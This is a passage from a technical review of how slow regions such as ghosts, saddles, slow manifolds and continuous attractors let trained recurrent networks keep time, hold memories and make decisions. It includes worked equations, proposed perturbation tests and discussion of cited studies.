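It is also unclear from the abstract how the network stores the interval. A ghost with a fixed r delays every state that comes from well upstream by the same amount, so it can't reproduce different intervals unless something else varies. The first interval may determine where the state starts, since the delay depends strongly on a starting point near the centre. This would make the timing sensitive to small errors. With r = 0.0001, an error of 0.001 in a starting position at the centre changes the delay by about 10 time units out of 157. Alternatively, activity in some other direction may persist after the first interval and change r by acting like a constant input.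 The network has only three units, so plotting the flow in a full paper could settle this.

### Timing with a constant input

The better-documented account of flexible timing doesn't involve a ghost. In *Flexible timing by temporal scaling of cortical responses*, Wang, Narain and colleagues (2018) trained monkeys to wait either 800 or 1,500 ms before moving their eyes or pressing a button. A coloured cue indicated which interval to wait. Many neurons in the medial frontal cortex went through the same pattern of activity for both intervals, but more slowly for the longer one.

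They also trained recurrent networks on the task. The strength of a constant cue specified the interval, a brief pulse marked the start, and the network responded when its output reached a fixed threshold. For each cue strength, the trained network had two attracting fixed points. The pulse pushed the state away from the first, and the state then travelled to the second, more slowly if the cue was stronger.

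Stine and Jazayeri (2025), in *Control Principles of Neural Dynamics Revealed by the Neurobiology of Timing*, point out that a constant input can't change the time constants of a linear system. If τ dx/dt = Mx + I, the matrix M determines every time constant, and the input I only moves the fixed point. In a network with tanh units, however, a strong input can change the speed by pushing the units towards saturation, where the slope of tanh is shallow and the units respond less to one another.

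Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a model of two units that inhibit each other and receive the same input. The model has two attractors with a saddle between them. If each unit inhibits the other with strength w and the slope of their response at the saddle is s, the difference between their activities grows there at the rate (ws − 1)/τ. The time constant of this growth is 5τ at ws = 1.2 and 10τ at ws = 1.1, so a stronger input that lowers the slope by only 8% doubles it. The nearby attractors also become weaker as ws approaches 1, which slows the whole trajectory.

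An analyst can distinguish scaling from a single ghost without intervening, by plotting speed against position for short and long trials. To stretch 800 ms to 1,500 ms by scaling, the network must divide the speed by 1.9 at every point of the path. If a single ghost accounts for the whole delay, the network must divide γ by 3.5, and the speed outside the bottleneck hardly changes. The scaling that Wang and colleagues recorded in the cortex was spread over the whole response, which is hard to explain with one ghost.

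In *Parametric control of flexible timing through low-dimensional neural manifolds*, Beiran, Meirhaeghe and colleagues (2023) found a slow manifold behind similar behaviour. They trained rank-two networks with four strengths of a constant cue, each standing for a different interval. The state was drawn to a curved manifold and drifted slowly along it. The cue changed the speed of the drift but barely changed the shape of the manifold. When the cue was stronger than any used in training, the low-rank networks produced longer intervals than they had learned, while networks without a rank limit stopped producing a ramp.

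In a second task the networks had to measure the interval between two pulses, as in the work of Ramesan and colleagues. For both types of network, the longest interval they could produce stayed close to the longest one they had learned. This ceiling is weak evidence for a ghost. A ghost does have a longest delay, π/√r, but the low-rank networks reached their ceiling by drifting along a manifold. When Beiran and colleagues added a constant input that indicated whether the intervals came from a short or a long range, new values of this input shifted the range of intervals that the low-rank networks could produce.

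Whether a stronger input speeds up or slows down a network doesn't identify the mechanism either. A stronger input slows the networks of Wang and colleagues, but *Engineering recurrent neural networks from task-relevant manifolds and dynamics* (2020) describes a designed network in which a stronger input speeds up the drift around a ring. At a ghost, an input can have either effect, depending on whether it points with or against the flow.

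Recent work has added timing mechanisms that have no single slow region. In *Dynamic control of sequential retrieval speed in networks with heterogeneous learning rules* (2024), the strength of an external input sets how fast a network runs through a stored sequence. The network has to learn which strength gives which speed, but can then use the same mapping for other sequences. *Learning sequence timing and control of replay speed* (2026) uses spiking neurons, which communicate by brief pulses, to store the opening of a pop song at its normal speed and at a third of that speed. Groups of neurons fire one after another, forming a delay line that bridges the gaps between notes, so the delay is the sum of many ordinary steps.

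### A proposed test

Suppose an analyst has found a ghost and calculated γ and β. Adding a constant input εv, where v is again the unit vector along the flow at the ghost, changes the minimum speed to γ + ε and leaves the Jacobian and the curvature as they were. If the ghost sets the delay, a full passage should now take

T(ε) = π/√(β(γ + ε)),

measured in time constants, and half as long if the state starts at the centre. There is nothing left to fit, since γ and β come from the equations and not from the delays. None of the studies discussed here has run this test on a trained network, so it is a proposal.

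The worked example is the one-unit network dx/dt = −x + 2 tanh(x) + 0.55, which has γ = 0.0172 and β = 0.707 at its ghost. The flow there points to the right, so adding ε means raising the constant input. The third column in the table comes from numerically integrating the full equation from x = −2 to x = 0. The last column gives the prediction for a rival mechanism, in which the state drifts at a constant speed of 0.0172 along a straight slow manifold whose length is chosen to give the same delay at ε = 0.

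| ε | Ghost formula | Full equation, −2 to 0 | Constant drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.01 | 44.2 | 41.9 | 68.4 |
| 0 | 28.5 | 26.2 | 28.5 |
| 0.01 | 22.7 | 20.3 | 18.0 |
| 0.03 | 17.2 | 14.8 | 10.4 |

The full equation gives times about 2.3 to 2.4 units shorter than the formula in every row, because the trajectory starts and ends at finite distances. This offset hardly depends on ε, so the changes in delay agree well even though the delays differ slightly. In a real network, the response time also includes time before and after the ghost, so it is safer to compare changes than ratios, or to estimate the offset once, at ε = 0, and subtract it everywhere.

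Constant drift along the manifold gives a different curve because the input speeds up the motion by the same factor everywhere. The manifold's delay is proportional to 1/(γ + ε), whereas the ghost's is proportional to 1/√(γ + ε). For small ε, the manifold's delay therefore changes by twice the percentage that the ghost's does.

If a ghost sets the delay, a plot of 1/T² against ε, with the offset removed, should be a straight line with slope β/π² that reaches zero at ε = −γ. At that input the two fixed points reappear and the response never comes. Fitting this line gives estimates of β and γ from the measured delays alone. If these agree with the values calculated from the equations, the ghost very likely sets the delay. A straight line with the wrong slope would suggest that the state passes a different ghost.

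If the state circles a limit cycle at a steady speed of 0.1, a constant input of 0.01 speeds it up on one side and slows it down on the other. The time for a full lap therefore changes by only about 0.5%, whereas the same input changes the passage time of the ghost in the table by 20%. The timing of a response given partway through a lap can change by up to roughly 10%. With no further input, a network on a limit cycle also repeats its response every lap, unless something downstream prevents it.

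Some networks fall between these cases. The ring with drift 0.001(1.2 + cos κ) is a slow manifold with a ghost on it, and a lap takes about 9,470 time units. If the ring is a flat circle of radius 1, a constant input of 0.0001 in the direction of the flow at the slowest point shortens the lap to about 7,920, or by 16%. The ghost formula predicts a reduction of 18%, while assuming constant drift gives 33%. So the ghost dominates the timing, even though the rest of the ring is slow too.

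### Running the test on a trained network

A second input of the same size, at right angles to v, makes a good control. At a ghost, v is a left zero eigenvector of the Jacobian, so to first order this second input has no effect on the speed along the channel, and a full passage should take almost as long as before. On a slow manifold, the input direction that affects the drift is usually not exactly v, because the weights are not symmetric, so the second input can change the drift noticeably.

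The formula assumes that the input εv adds directly to the rate of change, as in the equation with W outside the tanh. In the network of Dinc and colleagues, an ordinary input goes inside the tanh, so the tanh weakens it by a different factor for each unit, and the input also changes the Jacobian. In a simulation, the analyst can add εv outside the tanh instead.

The size of ε is a compromise. A change much smaller than γ may be hidden by noise or too small to resolve with the time step used. Dinc and colleagues used 5 ms steps, so their 100 ms delay lasts only 20 steps. Raising the minimum speed by half should shorten the delay to about 82 ms if the ghost is responsible and to 67 ms under constant drift, a difference of three steps. Rerunning the trained network with shorter steps would make this difference easier to measure, provided the network still produces the original delay.

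An input that is too large may rearrange the fixed points elsewhere. *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) analyses a trained network that chooses between two responses. As a constant sensory input rises from −0.015 to 0.020, the network goes through four saddle-node bifurcations. Two of them each create a pair of fixed points, and the other two each remove a pair. An analyst who changed this input without checking the fixed points might attribute the effect of a new attractor to the ghost. The fixed points therefore need recalculating at every ε, and several small values on both sides of zero are more informative than a single large one.

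## Finding how slow regions store a cue and gate the next input

In the delayed-activation task, the network has nothing to remember while it waits. Most tasks with a delay also require it to remember something, such as the direction of a target or which of two cues it received. A slow region can help, but only if states that represent different memories stay apart for as long as the task needs them.

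### Storing a continuous value

To store an angle or a position indefinitely, a network needs a continuous attractor, which is a line, ring or surface made entirely of fixed points that attract from the sides. Ságodi, Martín-Sánchez and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Continuous Attractor*, give a small example with two ReLU units that inhibit each other. With w for the strength of the inhibition, it reads

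dx₁/dt = −x₁ + max(0, 1 − w x₂), dx₂/dt = −x₂ + max(0, 1 − w x₁).

At w = 1, every state on the line segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1) is a fixed point. The eigenvalue is 0 along the segment and −2 across it.

Almost any change in the weights destroys this arrangement. While both units are on, the difference d = x₁ − x₂ follows dd/dt = (w − 1)d. At w = 0.99, d shrinks with a time constant of 100, which leaves one attractor in the middle. At w = 1.01, d grows, so the middle becomes a saddle and the two ends become attractors. In both cases, the state still returns to the segment within about half a time unit and then drifts along it at a speed of at most 0.007, so the network remains a usable memory over ten time units.

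Ságodi and colleagues explain this with a theorem by Neil Fenichel. It applies if the equations are smooth, the continuous attractor is bounded, and nearby states return to the attractor at a rate that nowhere approaches zero. If F then changes by a small amount ε, a manifold of the same shape remains close to the old one. The new manifold still attracts nearby states, and states on it stay on it, drifting along it at a speed proportional to ε. ReLU networks aren't smooth, so they need an extra condition, which the two-unit example meets. The theorem may also explain why small weight errors left the slow surface of the moving-average network roughly where it was.

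Ságodi and colleagues call what remains a "ghost" of the continuous attractor. "Slow manifold" is the clearer term, because unlike a ghost left by a saddle-node bifurcation, it is a whole line or surface and can contain true fixed points. Koch and Nandan leave open whether their definition of a ghost can be extended to such cases.

On a ring, typically either attractors and saddles alternate in equal numbers, or there are no fixed points and the state circulates. When Ságodi and colleagues added random errors to the weights of a six-neuron model of the fruit fly's sense of direction, the continuous ring broke up into 2 to 12 fixed points.

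### How the drift limits the memory

If η is the highest speed on the slow manifold, no state on it can travel further than ηt in time t, so the average memory error is at most ηt. In the two-unit network with w = 0.99, this limit is 0.071 after ten time units. The actual average over the segment is 0.034, because states near the middle drift more slowly. The limit is useless for long delays, since ηt eventually exceeds the size of the manifold.

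Ságodi and colleagues also prove a converse, that adding a suitable term no larger than η to F turns every state on the manifold into a fixed point. The highest drift speed therefore measures how far a network is from a perfect continuous memory, much as the minimum speed γ measures the size of the constant input that would turn a ghost into a fixed point.

After a very long delay, the error depends on the attractors instead. If N attractors are evenly spaced around a ring, with saddles halfway between them, a randomly chosen angle drifts by π/(2N) on average, or 15 degrees for six attractors. Ságodi and colleagues give an upper limit of 2π/N for a ring with N fixed points, but this also requires fairly even spacing. If all the fixed points lie close together, a state can drift much further before it reaches one.

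To test whether training produces such manifolds, they trained networks on two tasks that involve an angle. In one, the network had to remember the direction of a target for 50 to 400 steps. In the other, it had to track a heading for 256 steps, given only the speed of turning. They used simple networks with one of three activation functions, as well as LSTMs and GRUs, two designs in which learned gates control how much of its old activity each unit keeps. For each type, they trained ten networks at each of three sizes, with noise added to the state.

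They then ran each network without noise for 16 times the length of a trial. They kept the parts of 1,024 trajectories where the speed was below a thousandth of each trajectory's maximum, and fitted a closed curve through those parts. Fixed points are the places on the curve where the drift changes direction, so this method doesn't require searching for minima of q.

Most of the networks Ságodi and colleagues describe had a ring with alternating attractors and saddles, though the number of fixed points varied widely. A few had a slow torus, on which the state kept circulating while the remembered angle hardly changed. For the heading task, they analysed only networks with a normalised squared error below 1%. Their average error after 256 steps stayed within the limit set by the drift speed. Networks that did equally well at 256 steps could differ greatly later, and the final error was roughly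 inversely proportional to the number of fixed points.

The agreement with the limit mainly confirms that Ságodi and colleagues located the manifold correctly, because the limit follows from the definition of speed. The task also nearly requires a slow ring, since a network can't report any angle accurately after hundreds of steps if the stored angle changes quickly. The task doesn't determine the number of fixed points, which differed between networks.

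A cutoff relative to the maximum speed will also find slow stretches in any network whose state settles down. A gap between the eigenvalue along the ring and all the others is better evidence for a slow manifold, and Ságodi and colleagues show this gap in two example networks. *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks* avoids a speed cutoff. It starts from a known fixed point, fits a curved surface tangent to the slowest directions there, and derives a polynomial equation for the motion on that surface.

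*Understanding and controlling the geometry of memory organization in RNNs* plots the drift dκ/dt against κ for a rank-one network trained to add two numbers that arrive at different times. After training, the drift was almost zero for all κ between 0 and 2, the full range of possible sums.

### Later work on continuous memories

Gu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Divisive Normalization Shapes Low-Rank Slow Manifolds for Continuous Working Memory*, looked for a network design that learns flatter slow manifolds. Each unit in their network has an inhibitory partner that tracks the other units' activity, and the unit's input is divided by the partner's activity. On the heading task, the network's highest drift speed was lower than that of GRUs and LSTMs. On the remembered-target task, it was only about 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁴, but there is no comparison because the GRUs and LSTMs failed to learn that task.

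Gu and colleagues describe the rings in the GRUs and LSTMs as shattered into separate attractors. By the criterion of Ságodi and colleagues, such a ring is still a good memory if the drift between attractors is slow enough, so drift speed is a fairer basis for comparison than the type of fixed point. The counts of fixed points also need some care, because saddles often outnumbered attractors in the network with division. This can't happen on a single ring if every fixed point is clearly one or the other. Perhaps some weak attractors were counted separately as marginal points.

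Separate attractors can even be an advantage. In *High-resolution spatial memory requires grid-cell-like neural codes*, Cotteret, Kymn and colleagues (2025) note that separate attractors protect a memory against noise and uneven weights but lower its resolution. They show that this trade-off is most severe when each neuron responds around a single preferred value, as in the traditional models. *Symmetry, Defects, and Diffusion in Continuous-memory Recurrent Networks* (2026) derives more detailed limits on memory loss that distinguish errors along the manifold from errors across it.

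### Slow manifolds compared with stable points

A task with only a few possible memories doesn't need a continuous attractor, because the network can give each memory its own stable fixed point. In *Slow manifolds within network dynamics encode working memory efficiently and robustly*, Ghazizadeh and Ching (2021) compared this solution with a slow manifold. They trained 1,524 networks to process two noisy stimuli, each followed by a delay, and then report their sum. Each stimulus was a random signal derived from images of one of two handwritten digits, so there were three possible answers. Training constrained the network only during the delays and the response.

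To classify the networks, Ghazizadeh and Ching stopped each trial at the end of the delay and let the network run on without input:

- In 703 networks, the state stayed where it was, at a fixed point that represented the memory.
- In 534, it drifted along a slow manifold to a fixed point that was the same for every stimulus.
- In 182, it approached a limit cycle.
- In 105, it approached either a fixed point or a limit cycle, depending on the stimulus.

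These simulations lasted ten times as long as a trial, so an extremely slow region could still have looked like a fixed point.

The slow manifold in the second group differs from the rings above in that it leads to a single attractor with many eigenvalues near zero, so the state approaches it slowly from several directions. The network can read the memory from the state's position along the way, but every memory eventually disappears. When Ghazizadeh and Ching lengthened the delay, these networks tolerated up to twice the original delay before their performance gradually declined. The networks with memory fixed points still worked at five times the original delay.

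To measure robustness, they added noise to the first stimulus and calculated the squared difference between the resulting output and the correct one. The order was reversed on this measure. The networks with slow manifolds or limit cycles performed well as long as the variance of the noise was below that of the stimulus, and they tolerated noise more than ten times as strong. The networks with memory fixed points failed almost completely after modest noise. Ghazizadeh and Ching traced these failures to noise that built up while the network was processing the stimulus and carried the state into the basin of the wrong attractor, which cannot happen in a network with only one attractor.

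This result concerns noise that arrives while the network forms a memory, so it does not show that a slow manifold holds a memory more reliably than a stable point when noise arrives during the delay. Networks with strong initial feedback weights were also more likely to develop memory fixed points, and the networks with memory fixed points ended up with larger weights and more saturated units. A fairer test would compare networks that started from similar weights but developed different mechanisms.

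Later work shows that the mechanism depends on the details of the task. In *Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs*, networks that had to remember which of two cues they had seen tended to use slow points for short delays and limit cycles for long ones. If the output also had to return to zero after the response, nearly all of them used limit cycles. The two mechanisms can look identical during a trial, so an analyst has to run the network past the end of the trial to tell them apart. They can also occur together, as in *Short term memory by transient oscillatory dynamics in recurrent neural networks* (2020), where the state slows down near several slow points during the delay but later converges to a limit cycle.

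### Two ghosts for two cues

An attracting one-dimensional ghost can hold the state, but it separates memories poorly because all states leave it by the same exit. The only difference that remains between states is how far along the channel they are, which affects when they leave but not where they go. A network that must give different answers to two cues therefore needs more than a single ghost.

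Dinc and colleagues studied this problem with the delayed cue-discrimination task. The network receives a brief input of +1 or −1 and must output the same value after a delay. Rank-one networks didn't learn the task in practice, so the researchers used a rank-two network of 100 units, whose state they could plot on a plane.

This network learned the task in two stages. First it acquired two attractors, one for each answer. The cue now determined which attractor the state approached, but the network answered too early. In the second stage, a separate ghost formed on the way to each attractor, slowing the state so that the network answered after the delay. Further training adjusted the time the state spent near each ghost and lengthened the slow regions.

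The first stage is a useful control for interpreting the final network. With two attractors and no ghosts, the network already produced the correct output, but at the wrong time. The cue was stored in which basin the state had entered, and the ghosts added the delay. It would be misleading to call the ghosts the memory, although the state is near one of them while the network stores the cue.

The network also had to wait only 50 ms, or five time constants of its units. If a ghost alone provided this delay, γβ would have to be about 0.1 for a state that starts at the centre, or 0.4 for a full passage. At values this large, the state slows noticeably but doesn't come close to stopping, and the passage-time formula is only approximate.

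The network without a rank limit, which delayed one answer with a ghost and the other with a curved path, also learned to tell the cues apart first. Two new fixed points appeared early in training and let it assign the cues to the correct outputs, and the ghost formed only later.

### Holding the state for the second cue

The delayed match-to-sample task adds a second cue after the delay. The network must output 1 if the two cues are the same and 0 if they differ. A second cue of +1, for example, must produce an output of 1 if the first cue was +1 and 0 if it was −1. The network must therefore be in a different state for each first cue when the second cue arrives.

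Early in training, the rank-two network of Dinc and colleagues had several ghosts but gave the same response whatever the cues were. The ghosts delayed the output without preserving the information needed for the comparison. After training, the network had several cycles in its plane of states, with ghosts on and around them. During the delay, the state lingered near a ghost. The second cue then either pushed it onto a larger cycle, which produced an output of 1, or left it on a smaller one, where the output stayed at 0.

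A ghost gates an input by temporarily keeping the state close enough to the larger cycle for the second cue to push it there. If the cue comes too late, the state has left that region and the same push may have a different effect.

In the reduced equation dx/dt = r + x², a brief push of √r along the channel from the centre of the ghost halves the remaining time, from π/(2√r) to π/(4√r). A small push to the side has little effect because the state returns to the channel. To change the answer and not just its timing, the second cue must carry the state across a boundary into a region where the flow leads elsewhere. A complete explanation of the gate must therefore locate both the ghost that provides the waiting time and the boundary that separates the two answers.

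Early in training, the match-to-sample network without a limit on rank had one ghost that delayed the response on every trial. Later, the search also found the slow point mentioned earlier. If this point had an unstable direction, it could have helped with the comparison, because small differences between states grow along such a direction, whereas a ghost shrinks differences across its channel. Dinc and colleagues did not test whether the point played this role.

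After further training, the search no longer found the slow point, and the network had additional fixed points instead. The slow point may still have existed, because the search started from states on the network's trajectories and could have missed it if those trajectories had moved. Tracking the point from one training step to the next would show whether it vanished. The final network used both the new fixed points and the ghost to hold the state until the second cue, so the ghost was only part of the gate.

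### What the flow maps leave open

Dinc and colleagues show one representative network for each task and network type. They provide training videos for more of the rank-two networks but don't report how often a ghost forms, so their results show that trained networks can use ghosts in these tasks, but not that they usually do. *Random matrix theory of sparse neuronal networks with heterogeneous timescales* (2025) describes another solution to the match-to-sample task, in which each cue moves the state from one stable fixed point to another. The state can therefore stay at a fixed point indefinitely until the second cue arrives.

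A second limitation is that Dinc and colleagues set the inputs to zero, both when they searched the full-rank networks for slow points and when they plotted the flow of the rank-two networks. This is appropriate for the delay, when there is no input. But the gate operates while the second cue is on, and the cue changes F, so the ghost may turn into a fixed point or disappear during those 30 ms. This would be easy to check for the rank-two network, because the two equations for its state remain exact when the input is on. Plotting the flow for inputs of +1 and −1 would show where each cue sends the state and whether a boundary lies in between.

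Even with these plots, the analyst would be inferring the ghost's role from the shape of the flow. A direct test would change how long the ghost holds the state without changing the cues. As in the timing test, the analyst adds a constant input εv along the flow at the ghost, but only during the delay. The analyst then varies the delay to find the longest one at which the network still compares the cues correctly. If the ghost does the gating, halving the minimum speed should lengthen this longest delay by about 41%, and doubling the minimum speed should shorten it by about 29%, not counting the time the state spends before reaching the ghost and after leaving it.

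The other mechanisms lead to different predictions:

| What holds the state | Accuracy as the delay grows | Effect of εv on the longest delay |
|---|---|---|
| Ghost | High until the state leaves, then drops | Proportional to 1/√(γ + ε) |
| Stable fixed points | Stays high | None, until the input removes a fixed point |
| Slow manifold with steady drift | Declines gradually | Roughly proportional to 1/(γ + ε) |
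| Limit cycle without a ghost | Falls and recovers with each lap | Usually small |

In the rank-two network, some of the ghosts lie on a cycle, so the state may return to the same ghost after a lap and accuracy may recover. The analyst should therefore measure the delay at which accuracy first drops. The analyst should also apply εv on trials where the second cue comes early. If accuracy falls there too, the input has moved the state relative to the boundary, and the result is only weak evidence about the waiting time.

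A second intervention can show where the network stores the first cue. Just before the second cue arrives, the analyst moves the state to the slowest point of the nearest ghost. Copying the whole state from another trial would not help, because in any network the state determines everything that follows. If each first cue has its own ghost, the network should still compare the cues correctly after the move. If both first cues lead to the same ghost, the move erases the difference between them and the comparison should fail, which would mean the network had stored the first cue in the state's position relative to the ghost.

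## Finding how slow regions shape a decision

When a network chooses between two outcomes, a boundary in its state space separates the states that lead to one outcome from those that lead to the other. Slow regions can affect the choice in three ways. The state may land near a saddle on the boundary and stay there for a while before moving to one side. It may travel along a slow manifold, where its position reflects the evidence so far. Or the input may remove the stable point where the state sat before the decision, so that the state must pass through the ghost of that point to reach a choice.

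### A saddle between two memories

Sussillo and Barak's three-bit memory network illustrates the role of a saddle. The network stores the sign of the latest pulse on each of three inputs. Training changed only the output weights of its 1,000 units, but this also changed the recurrent dynamics because the outputs feed back into the network.

The search for fixed points started from 600 states on the paths between memories. The 26 fixed points are the eight memories, 16 saddles with one unstable direction, and two points with four unstable directions and no obvious use. Only 12 pairs of memories differ by a single bit, and some pairs have more than one saddle between them.

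Raising the size of one pulse from 0 to its normal value of 1 brought the state closer and closer to a saddle, where it slows down, before it finally switched memories.

This slowing comes from the saddle, not from a ghost. The saddle is a true fixed point that exists without any input, and the state lingers near it after the pulse has ended. If A is the size of the pulse and A_c is the size that would put the state exactly on the boundary, the state's distance from the boundary after the pulse is roughly proportional to |A − A_c|. The delay therefore grows as the logarithm of 1/|A − A_c| on both sides of A_c. The state leaves in opposite directions on the two sides, whereas an attracting one-dimensional ghost has only one exit. Sussillo and Barak plotted the paths but not the times, so the logarithmic delay is a prediction for their network.

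The same network can have both kinds of delay, depending on how long the input lasts. Without input, the one-unit network dx/dt = −x + 2 tanh(x) + I has attractors near −1.92 and 1.92 and a repeller at 0, which acts as the saddle. After a brief pulse, the state takes about 5.0 time units to reach 1 if the pulse leaves it at 0.01, and about 9.6 if the pulse leaves it at 0.0001. If the input instead stays on at 0.55, the state must pass the ghost described earlier and takes about 26 time units to get from −2 to 0.

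Sussillo and Barak left the input out of their search, which is reasonable for brief pulses. In a task with a lasting stimulus, such a search would miss any ghost that exists only while the stimulus is on.

### Evidence collected along a slow line

*Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex* (Mante, Sussillo and colleagues, 2013) compared a trained network with two monkeys on a task that requires accumulating evidence. The monkeys saw a cloud of moving coloured dots, and a cue indicated whether to judge the motion or the colour. The network received the cue and a noisy input for each feature, and had to output +1 or −1 at the end of the stimulus.

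With the sensory inputs off, the network had a row of approximate fixed points for each context, with a stable attractor at each end, one for each choice. The main text gives no numerical speed cutoff for these points. It describes them by their eigenvalues, one close to zero and the others with strongly negative real parts, as on a slow manifold. The network's position along the row represents the accumulated evidence about the relevant feature. The inputs push the network's state to the side of the row by an amount that reflects their current strength, and this displacement fades when the stimulus ends.

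Both features reach the network at full strength in both contexts, so the network has to stop the irrelevant one from accumulating. A brief motion pulse initially pushed the state about equally far along the row in either context, but the shift lasted only when motion was relevant. The left zero eigenvector s of the Jacobian, which Mante and colleagues call the selection vector, determines how much of the shift lasts. If u is the direction of the row and s is scaled so that sᵀu = 1, a pulse i causes a lasting shift of sᵀi.

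A system of two variables shows how this works:

dx/dt = y, dy/dt = −y.

Every point on the x-axis is a fixed point, and s = (1, 1). A pulse of (1, −1) moves the state one unit along the axis, but the state then drifts all the way back. A pulse of (0, 1) doesn't move the state along the axis at first, but the state ends up one unit further along it. In the trained network, the cue rotates s so that s is orthogonal to the irrelevant input.

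The same kind of network doesn't always learn a slow line. When Mante and colleagues trained it only on strong stimuli and without internal noise, it developed a saddle between two attractors. The state left the saddle quickly and ended in the same place for every stimulus strength. Long accumulation of evidence was unnecessary because there was no noise to average out. They trained another version to produce an urgency signal, a steady push towards one choice. In each context, this version had a single stable point and a curve of slow points along which the state drifted towards that stable point.

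Later work has revised parts of this account. *Data-driven reduced modeling of neural dynamics* analyses a 100-unit network trained on the task and points out that the "line attractor" isn't an attractor in the strict mathematical sense. The term is a heuristic name for a curve that trajectories approach when the sensory inputs are off and leave when the inputs are on, so "slow manifold" is a safer description.

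The explanation of how the network selects the relevant input is also one of several. Since the lasting shift is sᵀi, the cue can alter it by changing either s or i. *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions* shows that every recurrent network that solves the task mixes three components. They differ in whether the context changes the inputs or the recurrent dynamics, and in how quickly the difference between contexts appears after a pulse.

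Recordings of the monkeys' brain activity don't settle the matter. *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics* (Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani, 2024) fitted two linear models to the recordings. The model whose recurrent dynamics changed with the context performed as well as the one whose inputs changed slightly instead. *Prefrontal cortex exhibits multidimensional dynamic encoding during decision-making* (Aoi, Mante and Pillow, 2020) found that the activity first accumulates linearly and then rotates. A single slow line could therefore describe only the early phase well.

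### Adding up the words in a review

Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained four types of network to classify sentiment in three collections of reviews. Here the evidence is the words of the review, and the slow line is the curve of approximate fixed points mentioned earlier. To measure how long a word's effect lasts, they converted each eigenvalue λ of the one-word update into a decay time, τ = 1/|ln|λ||. The slowest direction had a decay time of about 1,000 words, and the next two had decay times of about 100. At the end of an average review of 175 words, about 84% of the first word's effect remains along the slowest direction and about 17% along each of the next two.

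The slow line carries a running total of how positive the words have been. Positive and negative words push the state in opposite directions along the line, and neutral words hardly move it. This total explains most of the networks' accuracy. On the IMDB film reviews, a simple classifier that ignores word order reached 88.5% accuracy, slightly more than any of the four networks. On the Yelp reviews it reached 93.4%, while the three gated network types reached 95.1% to 95.8%.

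The linear approximation around the line was less successful. Its error was about 10% for a single word, but the errors built up over a review, and the linearised network classified much worse than the original.

Maheswaranathan and colleagues suspected that the gated networks did better because they could handle phrases such as "not bad", which a running total gets wrong. *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) examined this with an artificial task in which "extremely" strengthened the next word and "not" affected the next four words. The trained network still had a line of slow points, but it also had faster directions whose decay corresponded to how long each modifier applied. For tasks with more than two classes, *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) describes the attractors as a simplex with N − 1 dimensions for N classes,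 such as a triangle for three classes.

The sentiment classifiers and the network of Mante and colleagues produce their output when the input ends, so their slow lines explain what evidence they keep but not how long they take to decide.

### What a stimulus does to the undecided state

Wong and Wang (2006), in *A Recurrent Network Mechanism of Time Integration in Perceptual Decisions*, model a decision that can be made at any time. They designed their model rather than training it, reducing a network of 2,000 spiking neurons to two variables, S₁ and S₂. Each variable describes the slow synapses of one of two neural populations, and each population excites itself and inhibits the other. The decision occurs when either population's firing rate reaches 15 Hz.

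BrainPy's *Analysis of a Decision-making Model* computes the positions of the model's five fixed points without a stimulus. The undecided network rests at an attractor near (0.10, 0.10). Two more attractors, near (0.57, 0.03) and (0.03, 0.57), hold a choice in memory, and a saddle separates each of them from the resting state. When both populations receive a 30 Hz stimulus, the model has only three fixed points: the two choice attractors and a saddle between them.

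Wong and Wang's diagram of the fixed points against stimulus strength shows that the resting state merges with two saddles at about 7 Hz and becomes a saddle itself. A fixed point remains, so there is no ghost, even though Wong and Wang write that the resting state vanishes. After a 30 Hz stimulus begins, the network's state first approaches this saddle and then moves away towards one of the choices.

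Unequal inputs need a separate argument. Near 7 Hz, the difference y = S₁ − S₂ should follow, after rescaling,

dy/dt = h + μy + y³,

where h is the bias towards one choice and μ rises with stimulus strength, passing zero at 7 Hz. If μ is negative, a large enough h makes the resting attractor merge with one of the old saddles, and this does leave a ghost. If μ is positive, the slope μ + 3y² is positive everywhere, so the speed has no minimum except at the saddle itself. By this argument, a ghost could contribute to reaction times only for biased stimuli weaker than about 7 Hz. The equation is reliable only near that value, but the calculations at 30 Hz fit the same picture, with a saddle that persists as the bias grows.

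The saddle also explains how reaction time depends on coherence, the percentage of dots that move together. Decisions become faster as coherence rises because the resting state gets farther from the saddle's stable manifold, which is the boundary between the choices. The saddle's time constants hardly change up to about 70% coherence. In the formula for delay at a saddle, (1/λ) ln(d/δ), δ therefore grows while λ stays nearly the same.

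Errors take longer than correct responses because the state has to cross the boundary, which tends to bring it near the saddle. Monkeys are also slower when they make errors. Reaction time depends on more than the saddle's unstable direction. At 30 Hz, the state approaches the saddle more slowly than it escapes, and noise often drives it away before it gets close.

At about 70% coherence, the saddle merges with the attractor for the less favoured choice and both vanish. They leave a ghost, which lies away from the path to the favoured choice, so it shouldn't delay a first decision, but it could delay a change of mind. In earlier simulations of the spiking network, a second stimulus in the opposite direction with coherence above about 70% could always reverse a decision, however late it came. When such a stimulus arrives, the state is near the attractor that the stimulus removes, so it has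 to pass the ghost. Just above the critical coherence, the time to reverse should be proportional to the inverse square root of the amount by which the coherence exceeds the critical value. Wong and Wang don't report these times, but the model is simple enough for anyone to check this prediction.

A stimulus may also be too weak to destabilise the undecided resting state. In *A Fluctuation-Driven Mechanism for Slow Decision Processes in Reverberant Networks*, Martí, Deco and colleagues (2008) propose that noise can then carry the network out of it. The spread of decision times could help distinguish such escapes from passage past a ghost.

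### How the decision times differ

The simplest equation for each mechanism shows what to look for in data. In the table, the saddle follows dy/dt = y + h and accumulation follows dy/dt = h, where h is the input strength and y moves from 0 to 1 in both. The ghost follows dx/dt = h + x², where h is how far the input exceeds the value that removes the undecided state, and the time given is for a full passage.

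| h | Saddle | Accumulation | Ghost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 100 | 31.4 |
| 0.02 | 3.9 | 50 | 22.2 |
| 0.04 | 3.3 | 25 | 15.7 |

Doubling the input halves the time T for accumulation, divides it by about 1.4 for a ghost, and shortens it by at most 0.7 time units at the saddle. For accumulation, a plot of 1/T against input strength should therefore be a straight line through zero. For a ghost, the straight line comes from plotting 1/T² against input strength, and it reaches zero at the input where the undecided state becomes stable again.

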